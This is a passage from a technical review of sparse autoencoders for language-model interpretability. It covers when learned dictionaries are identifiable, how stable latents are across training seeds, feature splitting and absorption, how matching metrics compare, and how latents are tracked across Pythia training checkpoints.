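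However, the loss doesn't reward the round trip from code to vector and back, because it compares activation vectors with their reconstructions and never compares codes. In the three-direction example, an encoder that always encodes $(1,1)$ as $\sqrt2\,d_3$ has no reconstruction error on that vector. But if the decoder builds the vector from $d_1 + d_2$, the encoder returns a different code. A TopK SAE can therefore reconstruct perfectly without satisfying the spark condition.

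Song and colleagues tested the argument on synthetic data with 16 random features in eight dimensions and three features active per sample. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and TopK the correct sparsity. After one-to-one matching, the TopK latents had an average absolute cosine of 0.97 with the true features, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. In so few dimensions, the best of 16 random directions typically has an absolute cosine of nearly 0.7 with any given target, so 0.63 may be little better than chance. They also found that agreement between seeds rose as agreement with the true features rose, and they propose measuring agreement between seeds when the true features are unknown.

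Agreement between SAEs can be a misleading substitute for agreement with the true features, because SAEs can partly agree on wrong directions. In a larger synthetic test by Wang, Quach and colleagues, with 100 features in 80 dimensions, ordinary TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with each other but only 0.48 with the true features.

Nelson and colleagues prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough for stable codes. They construct a dictionary in which two different pairs of latents span the same plane, much like $d_1$ and $d_2$ above with a second pair between them. With this dictionary, for any encoder there is another that reconstructs equally well but uses different latents on some inputs. Two SAEs could therefore have a decoder cosine of 1 for every matched pair and still fire differently. The dictionary is artificial because all its directions lie in a space with only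 as many dimensions as there are active latents, but it still rules out a general guarantee.

Their positive result replaces spark with a condition on the latents that the data use. For any two inputs, every combination of the latents active on either one must produce a vector of roughly the same length as its code, which holds when the latents' directions are close to perpendicular. If two SAEs both satisfy this condition, have a small reconstruction error on almost every input, and have sufficiently varied codes, then their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, and the disagreement shrinks to zero as the error does. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. They found that one of their assumptions about variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

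Another assumption about variety is that, for each latent, two independent inputs have some chance of sharing that latent and no other. This fails if an SAE has separate latents for "starts with S" and "short", because two inputs that share the "short" latent always share the "starts with S" latent too. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out absorption.

### Why training can miss the conditions

Real SAEs always leave some reconstruction error, so nearly parallel latents can replace each other. If an SAE uses a latent with a cosine of 0.99 to the correct one and adjusts its strength, it loses only about 2% of the correct latent's squared contribution. By comparison, the main GPT-2 SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* leave about 11% of the variance in activations unexplained. Trained dictionaries also often contain pairs of latents that point in nearly opposite directions,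 because TopK and ReLU don't allow negative activations. Such a pair has an absolute cosine close to 1, which puts the dictionary's coherence near its maximum.

The encoder can also be too simple to find the best sparse code. Finding it is a hard search problem even when the dictionary is known, but a standard SAE encoder just does one matrix multiplication and then sets small values to zero.

The theorems apply to SAEs that have already reached a low enough error, and don't cover how training gets there. The loss is non-convex, with many separate low points, and training from different seeds can end in different ones. Some of the resulting SAEs differ only in the order of their latents, which is harmless, but others contain different latents.

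Nelson and colleagues tried to fix several of these problems. Their AbsTopK variant allows negative activations, the iSAE adds a penalty on overlapping directions, and the iSAE-ME also refines each code over five steps. They trained each variant from several seeds and matched the latents one-to-one by decoder cosine similarity. In the table, overlap is the number of matched latents active in both SAEs on an input, divided by the number active in either. The synthetic data use 4,096 random directions.

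| SAE | Synthetic, mean cosine | Synthetic, overlap | Pythia-160M, mean cosine | Pythia-160M, overlap | Pythia-160M, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data, the full set of changes recovers almost the same dictionary and codes every time. The comparison puts plain TopK at a disadvantage, because the true activation values are negative half the time and TopK can't represent that with a single latent. The encoder was a bottleneck for AbsTopK. When Nelson and colleagues replaced it with a slower search algorithm and kept the same dictionaries, the overlap rose from 0.49 to 0.91.

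On Pythia-160M the pattern reverses. The iSAE-ME has the lowest reconstruction error of the four but also the lowest mean cosine and overlap, so lower error did not bring more agreement on which latents to use. The same happens on DINOv2. The iSAE-ME's activation values do differ less between seeds than TopK's, by 30% of their typical size instead of 49%. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, though they also consider that the SAEs may be too small for the data.

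### Giving the latents an order

Wang, Quach and colleagues address the arbitrary order of latents by building an order into the loss. Their ordered SAE has to reconstruct each vector from its first latent alone, from its first two, and so on up to all $n$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} p_\ell\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert x - \sum_{j\le \ell} z_j d_j \Big\rVert^2.$$

The weights $p_\ell$ sum to 1. Because early latents appear in more terms, the loss is lower when common features come first. Wang, Quach and colleagues present a theorem that if the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition and no activation is negative, any SAE that minimizes this loss has exactly the true latents, sorted from most to least frequent.

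The theorem is false as stated. Suppose two equally common features have a cosine of 0.8, only one is active at a time, and the loss gives equal weight to the error from the first latent alone and the error from both latents together. With the true latents, the first alone misses half the inputs completely, for an error of 0.5, while both together have no error, so the loss is 0.25. If the SAE instead uses a single latent halfway between the two features for every input, both errors are 0.10 and the loss is 0.10, lower than for the true pair. This example contradicts the proof's assumption that an SAE with an unused last latent and some remaining error can't be a minimum.

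The method may still help in practice. In the test with 100 features, whose frequencies fell steadily from common to rare, the ordered SAE had an average cosine of 0.81 with the true features, against 0.48 for ordinary TopK, and its order had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the true order. This version trained its latents in stages, freezing the early ones first. On Gemma-2-2B, without the freezing, ordered SAEs kept a more consistent order across seeds than the alternatives, but their latents agreed less on average, with only the early latents agreeing more. A reliable order would reduce the computation needed for matching, but a matching algorithm can already undo a reordering, and it can't correct for latents that differ in content.

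### Different latents for the same plane

Two dictionaries can differ in every latent and still reconstruct the same part of the activation space. For example, suppose three latents lie in a plane at 0°, 120° and 240°. Every vector in the plane lies between two neighbouring latents, so a non-negative combination of those two reconstructs it exactly. Rotating all three latents by 60° gives a new set at 60°, 180° and 300°, which can also reconstruct every vector with at most two latents. But each latent in one set is 60° from the nearest latents in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match at a cutoff of 0.7.

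If activations are spread evenly around the plane, nothing in the data favours either set. If most of them lie along the first three directions, the first set needs one latent for each of those activations, while the second needs two. An L1 penalty would favour the first set, because the penalty for a vector of length one is 1 instead of 2. A TopK SAE that always has two slots available for this plane does no better with the first set than with the second. The ambiguity therefore depends on both the data and how the SAE enforces sparsity.

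*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests this mechanism on synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty point in generic directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each sample is the sum of eight features at equal strength. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark of the true dictionary is at most 3. The uniqueness condition requires a spark greater than 16.

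TopK SAEs trained from several seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly, and did so in nearly every seed. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared in another seed only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly. As a group, however, these latents occupied a space with fewer effective dimensions, and the spaces from different seeds overlapped more than chance would predict, so the SAEs found roughly the right region but split it into different latents.

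Rotation within the plane probably isn't the whole explanation. If four latents are spaced evenly around a plane, every direction in the plane is within 45° of one of them, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.707, just above the usual 0.7 cutoff. If every SAE had spread several latents around the plane, most of them would have matched. The SAEs may have used fewer latents there or mixed in directions from outside the plane.

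The samples also contained more information about the individual features than the SAEs used. The researchers partially recovered the true directions by clustering samples on which only one unstable latent was active. The experiment shows that low-rank features are enough to make latents unstable, but it doesn't show that they cause the instability in real models.

### A split that looks like a new feature

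Suvorikova and colleagues model splitting in its simplest form. A parent latent in one SAE fires with strength $z$. In the other SAE, several children divide the parent's inputs, and each fires with the same strength $z$ on its own share. The parent and children all have the same decoder direction, so the children together add exactly what the parent added to the reconstruction.

Let $m$ be the parent's activation energy, the average of $z^2$, and $m_i$ the part of it that falls on child $i$'s inputs. The parent and child fire together only on those inputs, so the average product of their activations is $m_i$. Their uncentred similarity is therefore

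$$\rho_{\text{act}} = \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m\,m_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}.$$

Suppose one child takes 64% of the energy and the other 36%. Their similarities to the parent are 0.8 and 0.6. A one-to-one match with a cutoff of 0.7 pairs the parent with the first child and leaves the second unmatched. If the SAE with the parent comes from an earlier checkpoint, a researcher would count one surviving latent and one new one, even though the model represents the same thing as before. If it comes from the later checkpoint, the researcher would instead conclude that a latent had disappeared.

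The count also depends on how evenly the parent splits. With three equal children, each child's similarity to the parent is 0.58, so three new latents seem to replace the parent. But the decoder cosines are all 1, so nearest-neighbour matching links every child to the parent, while one-to-one matching has to choose a child arbitrarily.

There are two ways to detect such a split from the firing patterns. The squares of the children's similarities to the parent add up to 1, as in $0.64 + 0.36$, and the children's summed activations have a similarity of exactly 1 with the parent. Optimal transport on these latents alone sends 64% of the parent's weight to the first child and 36% to the second. In a full dictionary, other latents compete for the same weight, so the proportions may differ.

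### Absorption in the same terms

In the absorption model, the first SAE has a general latent and a specific latent with perpendicular directions $d_{\text{gen}}$ and $d_{\text{sp}}$. The general latent is active whenever the specific one is, and on those inputs its activation is a constant $c$ times as large. The second SAE's general latent is silent there, and a single absorbing latent represents both features, with direction and activation

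$$d_{\text{abs}} = \frac{d_{\text{sp}} + c\,d_{\text{gen}}}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}, \qquad z_{\text{abs}} = \sqrt{1+c^2}\;z_{\text{sp}}.$$

Multiplying the two gives the same total contribution as before.

If the absorbing latent takes a fraction $\varphi$ of the general latent's energy, the activation similarities are:

| | General latent, second SAE | Absorbing latent |
|---|---|---|
| General latent, first SAE | $\sqrt{1-\varphi}$ | $\sqrt{\varphi}$ |
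| Specific latent, first SAE | 0 | 1 |

With $\varphi = 0.2$, the two general latents match easily by either score, with an activation similarity of 0.89 and a decoder cosine of 1, even though the second misses inputs that carry a fifth of the energy. At a cutoff of 0.7, they still match until absorption exceeds 51%. The specific latent and the absorbing latent always match perfectly on activation, even though one of them carries an extra feature. Their decoder cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$, which is still 0.98 when $c$ is 0.2. Optimal transport does detect the missing inputs in this model, because it sends exactly the fraction $\varphi$ of the general latent's weight to the absorbing latent as the smoothing constant approaches zero.

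Real latents don't fit these models exactly. In the split model, the child latents never fire together and they share exactly the same direction, whereas the base64 latents from Bricken and colleagues merely favoured letters or digits. The absorption model requires two activations in fixed proportion, and both models assume that the two SAEs produce identical reconstructions. They also hold the language model fixed. Between checkpoints, the language model might stop using a feature on some inputs and develop a new one for them, which could produce the same similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 as a split.

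## Retraining autoencoders on an unchanged model

Two SAEs that differ only in seed receive identical activations from the same model, so a difference in the model cannot cause any mismatch between them. Their match rate is therefore the control for comparisons between checkpoints and between models.

Suppose 55% of latents match between autoencoders trained on two different checkpoints. The model's extra training explains little of the mismatch if 60% match between autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds, but most of it if 95% do.

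### How much two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose ran this control on Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the model's sixth feedforward block, using the first 8 billion tokens of the model's training text in the same order. Under their strict rule, which requires the encoder and decoder matches to agree, 42% of the latents counted as shared. On a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs had 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%.

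Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for nine seeds in all, and counted the latents in each SAE that none of the other eight shared. On average, these made up about 35% of the dictionary. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of appearing under each new seed, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, since $0.58^8 \approx 0.013$. Latents must therefore differ widely in how likely they are to reappear. The unshared portion shrank slowly as seeds were added. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that doesn't, though nine seeds are few for an extrapolation.

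Many of the latents without a match, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, have a clear meaning. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted which texts activate it. Latents shared by more seeds scored higher on average, but many orphans also scored well. One orphan fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its closest match under the other seed had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and fires on short strings of characters inside longer words. The second SAE therefore had no single latent for those country names, although several latents together might have represented them.

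Rarity explains only some of the orphans, since many fired more often than the latents that all nine SAEs shared.

Because the seed has so much influence on the result, SAEs trained from the same seed can look more alike than they otherwise would. Paulo and Belrose raise this objection to SAE Match's results on Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The same problem can arise with checkpoints. If every SAE starts from the same weights, the match rate between two checkpoints could exceed the rate between two seeds on one checkpoint, so the two-seed control would no longer give an upper limit. A common seed may still be sensible for following latents over time, but some of the continuity will come from the shared starting weights.

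### Stable and unstable latents

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 SAEs to measure how likely each latent is to reappear in another SAE. All were TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active per token. A latent's reappearance rate is the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contain a match for it. The average rate was about 0.75, but relatively few latents were near the average. Many reappeared in almost every SAE, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

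In the paper, a latent counts as stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. One table lists 52% of latents as stable and 9.8% as unstable. Another lists 45% and 8.0% for what appears to be the same setting, and the paper does not explain the difference.

To test how much stable and unstable latents matter, the researchers set the activations of randomly chosen latents from each group to zero and rebuilt the activation vectors from the rest. They measured how much of the variance in activations the SAE still explained, and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token when it ran on the rebuilt vectors. Because unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. At those averages, four unstable latents together fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent. Removing the unstable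 latents still did much less damage on both measures.

So rarity alone can't explain why unstable latents have so little effect. They also tend to fire more weakly. But average loss on ordinary text gives little weight to unusual inputs, so an unstable latent could still matter to someone monitoring a rare kind of text, such as base64.

Descriptions of unstable latents also typically mention spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro". Stable latents more often respond to a phrase or a grammatical role, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appears in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% of descriptions for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. After seeing 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone.

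Unstable latents rarely reappear individually, but their directions come from a similar region of activation space under every seed. The researchers measured effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions a set of directions spreads over. It was about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable latents, and about 620 for equally large sets of stable ones. The main directions of one SAE's unstable set also captured the unstable sets of other SAEs almost as well as they captured the set they came from.

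These subspaces are large, so some overlap is inevitable. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture, on average, 59% of a random vector's squared length. A second test gives better evidence that the region is specific to unstable latents. The researchers trained a linear classifier to identify unstable latents from their decoder directions in one SAE, then applied it to another. Its F1 score was about 0.7, nearly the same as on the first SAE, compared with about 0.2 for labeling every latent unstable.

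This fits the paper's synthetic experiment, where SAEs found the right plane but divided it differently. When an unstable latent disappears under a new seed, other latents may well represent the same part of the activations.

### Why 42% and 0.75 are not comparable

A reader could easily take 0.75 to mean that GPT-2's SAEs are nearly twice as consistent as Pythia's. Song and colleagues report yet another figure, 0.80, for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of $n$ latents with unit-length decoder directions $d_j$ and $d'_k$, it is

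$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big|\langle d_j, d'_{\pi(j)}\rangle\big|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. In words, it is the average absolute cosine after the best one-to-one match.

| | Paulo and Belrose | *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M |
| Activations | Sixth feedforward block | Residual stream, layer 7 | Residual stream, layer 8 |
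| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Condition for a match | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 | No cutoff |
| Result | 42% of latents shared | Mean reappearance rate 0.75 | Mean cosine 0.80 |

The first two results are the same kind of quantity, because the reappearance rate averaged over latents equals the share of latents that match in each other SAE, averaged over those SAEs. The gap between 42% and 75% must therefore come from differences in the matching rule, models, layers or training settings.

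*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* lets several latents match the same partner, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matched latents. Requiring the encoders to match as well as the decoders can have a much larger effect. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and scored them both ways. In one setting, 48% of latents had a partner with a decoder cosine above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. The gap may be smaller on language models, but the example rules out any fixed conversion between the two scores.

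Song and colleagues' PW-MCC of 0.80 is an average cosine similarity across matched pairs of latents, not the share of latents that match. A dictionary in which three quarters of the latents match at 0.95 and the rest at 0.35 would score 0.80, as would one in which every latent matches at 0.80. Their SAEs were closer to the first case. About 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58, while the others ranged down to 0.07.

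Matched latents with a low cosine similarity usually had different meanings. A language model rated how similar the two descriptions in each pair were, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Each average came from only 20 pairs.

### What changes the overlap

Training SAEs for longer makes their latents more consistent across runs, but the gains shrink. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap rose with training time. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* varied training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable latents kept rising, but more and more slowly.

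Both studies also found that TopK SAEs agree less when more latents are active per token. Agreement also depends on the type of SAE, as these results from GPT-2 show.

| SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
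| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The older ReLU design is the most stable, but it reconstructs activations less well, needing 91 active latents to explain about as much variance as TopK does with 32. JumpReLU is a better compromise. It can explain as much variance as TopK with 80 active latents and has only a third as many unstable latents, although it uses somewhat more latents per token.

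Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between seeds for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. This helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU SAEs, reported that seeds shared more than 90% of their latents.

Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with TopK and the closely related BatchTopK ahead of the ReLU SAE. A likely reason is that PW-MCC gives every latent equal weight, and their ReLU SAEs had more latents that almost never fired. Such latents agree poorly between runs, even in their TopK SAEs, where those that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones. They also chose each design's settings to maximize PW-MCC, while the GPT-2 study compared designs at similar levels of sparsity.

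The effect of width is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs overlapped less. One possible reason is that spare latents give training more ways to represent the same feature. Song and colleagues saw this in synthetic data, where SAEs with twice as many latents as true features recovered the features well but agreed less with each other. But *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found no consistent trend. Increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 lowered the share of unstable latents from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

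Overlap also depends on the model and the layer. At the smallest width, the share of unstable latents in GPT-2 fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. Overlap was lowest for a GPT-2 with random weights. SAEs trained on its activations had very few stable latents, though many latents still received high scores for their descriptions.

This last result matters for studies of training because a model's earliest checkpoints are close to random. If SAEs trained on the same early checkpoint with different seeds learn different features, they will also match poorly with SAEs from later checkpoints, whatever the model has learned in between. Each checkpoint and layer therefore needs its own seed comparison as a control, since one done on the final checkpoint can't serve for the whole training run.

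### Attempts to make SAEs more consistent

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should treat consistency as a goal when they design and tune SAEs. They reached their score of 0.80 this way, by trying a range of settings and keeping those with the highest agreement across three seeds. The score is best read as what careful tuning can achieve on that layer, and other SAEs may do worse.

Jedryszek and Crook changed the training loss. They added a penalty on the size of the SAE's own weights:

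$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_w\big(\lVert W_{\text{enc}}\rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2\big).$$

Here $\lVert W\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix $W$. With decoder directions fixed at length one, the decoder term is constant and the penalty affects only the encoder. The penalty probably suppresses weak latents. If a latent does little for reconstruction, nothing offsets the steady shrinking of its encoder row, and eventually its activation is never among the $k$ largest, so the latent stops firing.

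On TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of latents that passed the strict rule from under 2% to about 35%. But these are percentages of live latents only, and about 90% of the dictionary died. With 40 active latents per token, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The penalty therefore increased the number of shared latents from at most about 330 to about 600.

Without the penalty, the average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour was also unusually low, at most 0.32. The best of 16,384 random directions in that space would have a cosine of about 0.18. Part of the gain may therefore come from fixing a training setup that produced inconsistent latents.

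Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents to check.

They also tested whether the penalty makes latents more useful for steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model writes. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% with the penalty. However, the 13.0% figure excludes 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalized SAE because they had no valid description. Counting those as failures would reduce the rate to 8.0%.

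A different approach is to select stable latents after training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. On standard interpretability tests, its latents had slightly better descriptions, but it scored slightly worse on two tests of removing or changing specific information. The method requires many SAEs to build one, and the further training made some of the selected latents less reproducible again, evidently because some unstable directions help reconstruction.

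One could also train several SAEs together and reward them for agreeing. Song and colleagues object that this reduces disagreement without removing its cause. It also makes agreement much weaker evidence that the SAEs have found something in the model, because the loss pushes them to agree whether or not they have.

### Arbitrary decompositions or imperfect training

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activation space in a useful way, but that researchers should not treat its latents as a complete list of the features the model uses. On this view, different seeds produce different divisions, and there may be no single correct one. Song and colleagues reply that perfect agreement between runs is unrealistic but high agreement is achievable, and that a decomposition is more useful if it comes out the same each time, even if it is not the only correct one. Researchers could then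 reuse descriptions and check each other's findings.

About half of the latents in the GPT-2 study appeared under nearly every seed, and they accounted for most of the reconstruction, so the evidence doesn't support calling the whole dictionary arbitrary. Such latents were nearly absent in a GPT-2 with random weights. This suggests that they depend on what the model has learned, since artifacts of SAE training would appear in both models.

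Unstable latents remained after 10 billion tokens of training, and most of the remedies have drawbacks, such as worse reconstruction or a much smaller dictionary. JumpReLU is a partial exception, but it still leaves more than a third of latents outside the stable group. Paulo and Belrose suggest that instability increases with scale, citing the low overlap on Llama 3 8B. But the Gemma-2 2B SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* had fewer unstable latents than most of those on GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, which are much smaller models, so the effect of model size is still unclear.

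When matching features, it helps to measure each latent's stability across seeds. If a latent appears under nearly every seed at one checkpoint and under none at the next, the model has probably changed. The disappearance of a latent that appeared under only one seed is very weak evidence of change. Seed stability also predicts other kinds of match. In GPT-2, stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to have a close counterpart in the next layer.

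### Changing the width

Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change the number of latents. When Bricken and colleagues did this, the base64 latent split into three. Under one-to-one matching, at least two of the three would count as new.

But not every additional latent is a fragment of an old one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tells the two cases apart by stitching, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the smaller SAE's performance, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and Leask calls it novel. Leask uses the term reconstruction latents for those that behave much like ones the smaller SAE already has and can replace them.

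Novel latents mean that the smaller SAE was incomplete and that a latent can be new to the dictionary without being new to the model. A researcher who trains a wider SAE on a later checkpoint and finds unfamiliar latents would first need to check whether a wider SAE on the earlier checkpoint contains them too.

Leask's second method tests whether latents can be broken down further. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, so it approximates each direction as a combination of a few more basic ones. Leask found that latents in a large SAE often decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller one. In Chanin and colleagues' example from Gemma-2-2B, the latent for "short" has a small "starts with S" component. A meta-SAE might separate this kind of mixture.

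Larger SAEs find information that smaller ones miss, but some of their latents are combinations of simpler parts, so increasing the size of an SAE may not reach the smallest units of the model's representation. Decomposing a latent doesn't establish whether the model uses the latent or its parts, because a direction can be a sum of two others and still act as a single unit in later layers. Leask et al. suggest either looking for other methods to find basic units or choosing the SAE width that suits the task.

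Chanin and colleagues measured splitting on a task with known answers, identifying a word's first letter. They trained a classifier that could use only $k$ latents and checked how much its F1 score improved when they allowed one more. A large improvement means the extra latent covers words the earlier ones missed. For the letter L, the score rose sharply from one latent to two, so "starts with L" was split across at least two latents. The score for N barely changed. Across Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, splitting was more common in SAEs with fewer active latents per token.

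Measuring absorption starts with the same classifier. Once Chanin and colleagues had identified all the main latents for a letter, they could look for words that should activate these latents but instead activate a more specific latent that carries the letter information. Such cases were more frequent in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. The measurement uses one SAE at a time and involves no matching, so Gemma Scope's common seed doesn't inflate the rate as it can inflate matches between layers.

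Absorption is probably not the main reason that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption increases when fewer latents are active and when training runs longer, but both changes make SAEs from different seeds share more features. They found no absorption in their SAEs, though the available test has mostly been used on the residual stream and may not work well on feedforward outputs.

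The two findings create a trade-off in choosing the sparsity of a TopK SAE. With fewer active latents, more of the dictionary reappears when the SAE is retrained with a new seed, but general latents are more likely to stay inactive on some inputs where specific latents activate instead.

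## Separate autoencoders at successive training checkpoints

Both the language model and the SAEs change during pretraining, and researchers must decide how to link the SAE at one checkpoint to the SAE at the next. Two studies of the Pythia models do this differently. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) start each SAE from the weights of the previous one, so each latent keeps its index throughout. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues train every SAE from scratch and match the latents afterwards.

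A latent inherited from an earlier checkpoint's SAE can persist because of its initialization, even if an SAE trained from scratch on the later checkpoint would never have learned it. When each SAE is trained from scratch, latents can seem to appear or disappear only because the second SAE divided the activations differently. *Learning to Read Out* calls matching between separately trained SAEs error-prone for this reason and fits one dictionary to all checkpoints together.

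### Passing one autoencoder along

In their method, SAE-Track, Xu and colleagues train the first SAE from random weights on the activations of the untrained language model. They then copy it, continue training the copy on the activations of the next checkpoint, and repeat. In their example on Pythia-410M, the first SAE gets 300 million tokens, the next four get 5 million each, and the rest get 15 million each. The series covers the first 33 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints and then every fifth one, so the later SAEs are 5,000 training steps apart, while the early ones are only a few steps apart.

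The method relies on activations changing gradually. Xu and colleagues prove that one step of plain gradient descent moves an activation vector by at most $\eta L G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ is the maximum length of the gradient, and $L$ is the most the vector can move per unit change in the weights. The proof doesn't cover the more elaborate optimizers usually used to train language models. Over 5,000 steps, the bound is also 5,000 times as large, so it doesn't guarantee that a latent will still fit the activations at the next checkpoint.

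To see what happened to individual latents, the researchers sampled 256 of them and read the texts that activated each one most strongly at different checkpoints. They distinguish token-level latents, which fire mostly on one token, such as "century", from concept-level latents, which fire on related tokens. One of the latter fires on both "authentication" and "getRole()", which have to do with user authentication in software. The latents followed three patterns:

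- Maintaining: a token-level latent keeps firing on the same token.
- Shifting: a latent changes from one meaning to another, which can be a different token or a broader concept.
- Grouping: a latent with noisy activations settles on a single token or concept.

Token-level latents were present from the start, while concept-level latents formed later, with much of the change visible around steps 5,000 to 11,000 of 143,000. Both kinds eventually stabilized.

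These patterns describe what happens to a numbered slot in the dictionary. If the model drops one feature and develops an unrelated one, and the SAE reuses the old latent for the new feature, SAE-Track records a shift, as if one feature had turned into the other. It has no category for new features, because every latent exists from the first checkpoint, and Xu and colleagues exclude latents that never fire from their analysis.

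An appendix to the SAE-Track paper explains that the first SAE's latents can't all be followed to the end, because meanings shift, activations that were separate can merge, and checkpoints are sometimes far apart. The paper presents SAE-Track as a tool for studying how latents change and doesn't claim that it tracks each one strictly.

### Measuring how a latent forms

The three patterns depend on human judgment, so Xu and colleagues also define a progress measure. For each latent $i$, they find the 25 tokens, in context, that activate it most strongly at the final checkpoint. They run the same texts through every earlier checkpoint and compare the activation vectors at those tokens. If $A_i^t$ is the set of 25 vectors at checkpoint $t$ and $R^t$ is a set of vectors at randomly chosen tokens, the measure is

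$$M_i(t) = \overline{\cos}(A_i^t) - \overline{\cos}(R^t),$$

where $\overline{\cos}$ is the average cosine over all pairs in a set. A high value means that the latent's tokens are more alike inside the model than random tokens are.

The measure is high from the beginning for token-level latents, probably because all 25 tokens are the same word and an untrained network still passes on much of the word's embedding. For concept-level latents, it starts low, rises and then levels off. Most of the curves are smooth, which suggests that these groupings form gradually.

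This measure is SAE-Track's best protection against the bias from inherited SAE weights. It uses the SAE only to choose the 25 tokens and takes the values themselves from the model's activations, so the inherited weights can't cause the rise. A second version compares SAE codes instead of activations and lacks this protection.

However, the choice of tokens creates a different bias. The 25 tokens were chosen because the final model represents them similarly, so they are likely to look more scattered at any earlier checkpoint. Tokens chosen for their similarity at an early checkpoint might well appear to spread out over time. Repeating the measurement with such tokens would show how much of the rise comes from choosing tokens at the final checkpoint.

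The measure also fails when all activations are alike. Early in the training of one GPT-2 model, even random tokens had cosine similarities close to 1, so a latent's own tokens could be almost no more similar than that. SAE-Track became unstable around the same point in training. Xu and colleagues saw activations become this similar in only one of the models they tested.

### Testing for inherited continuity

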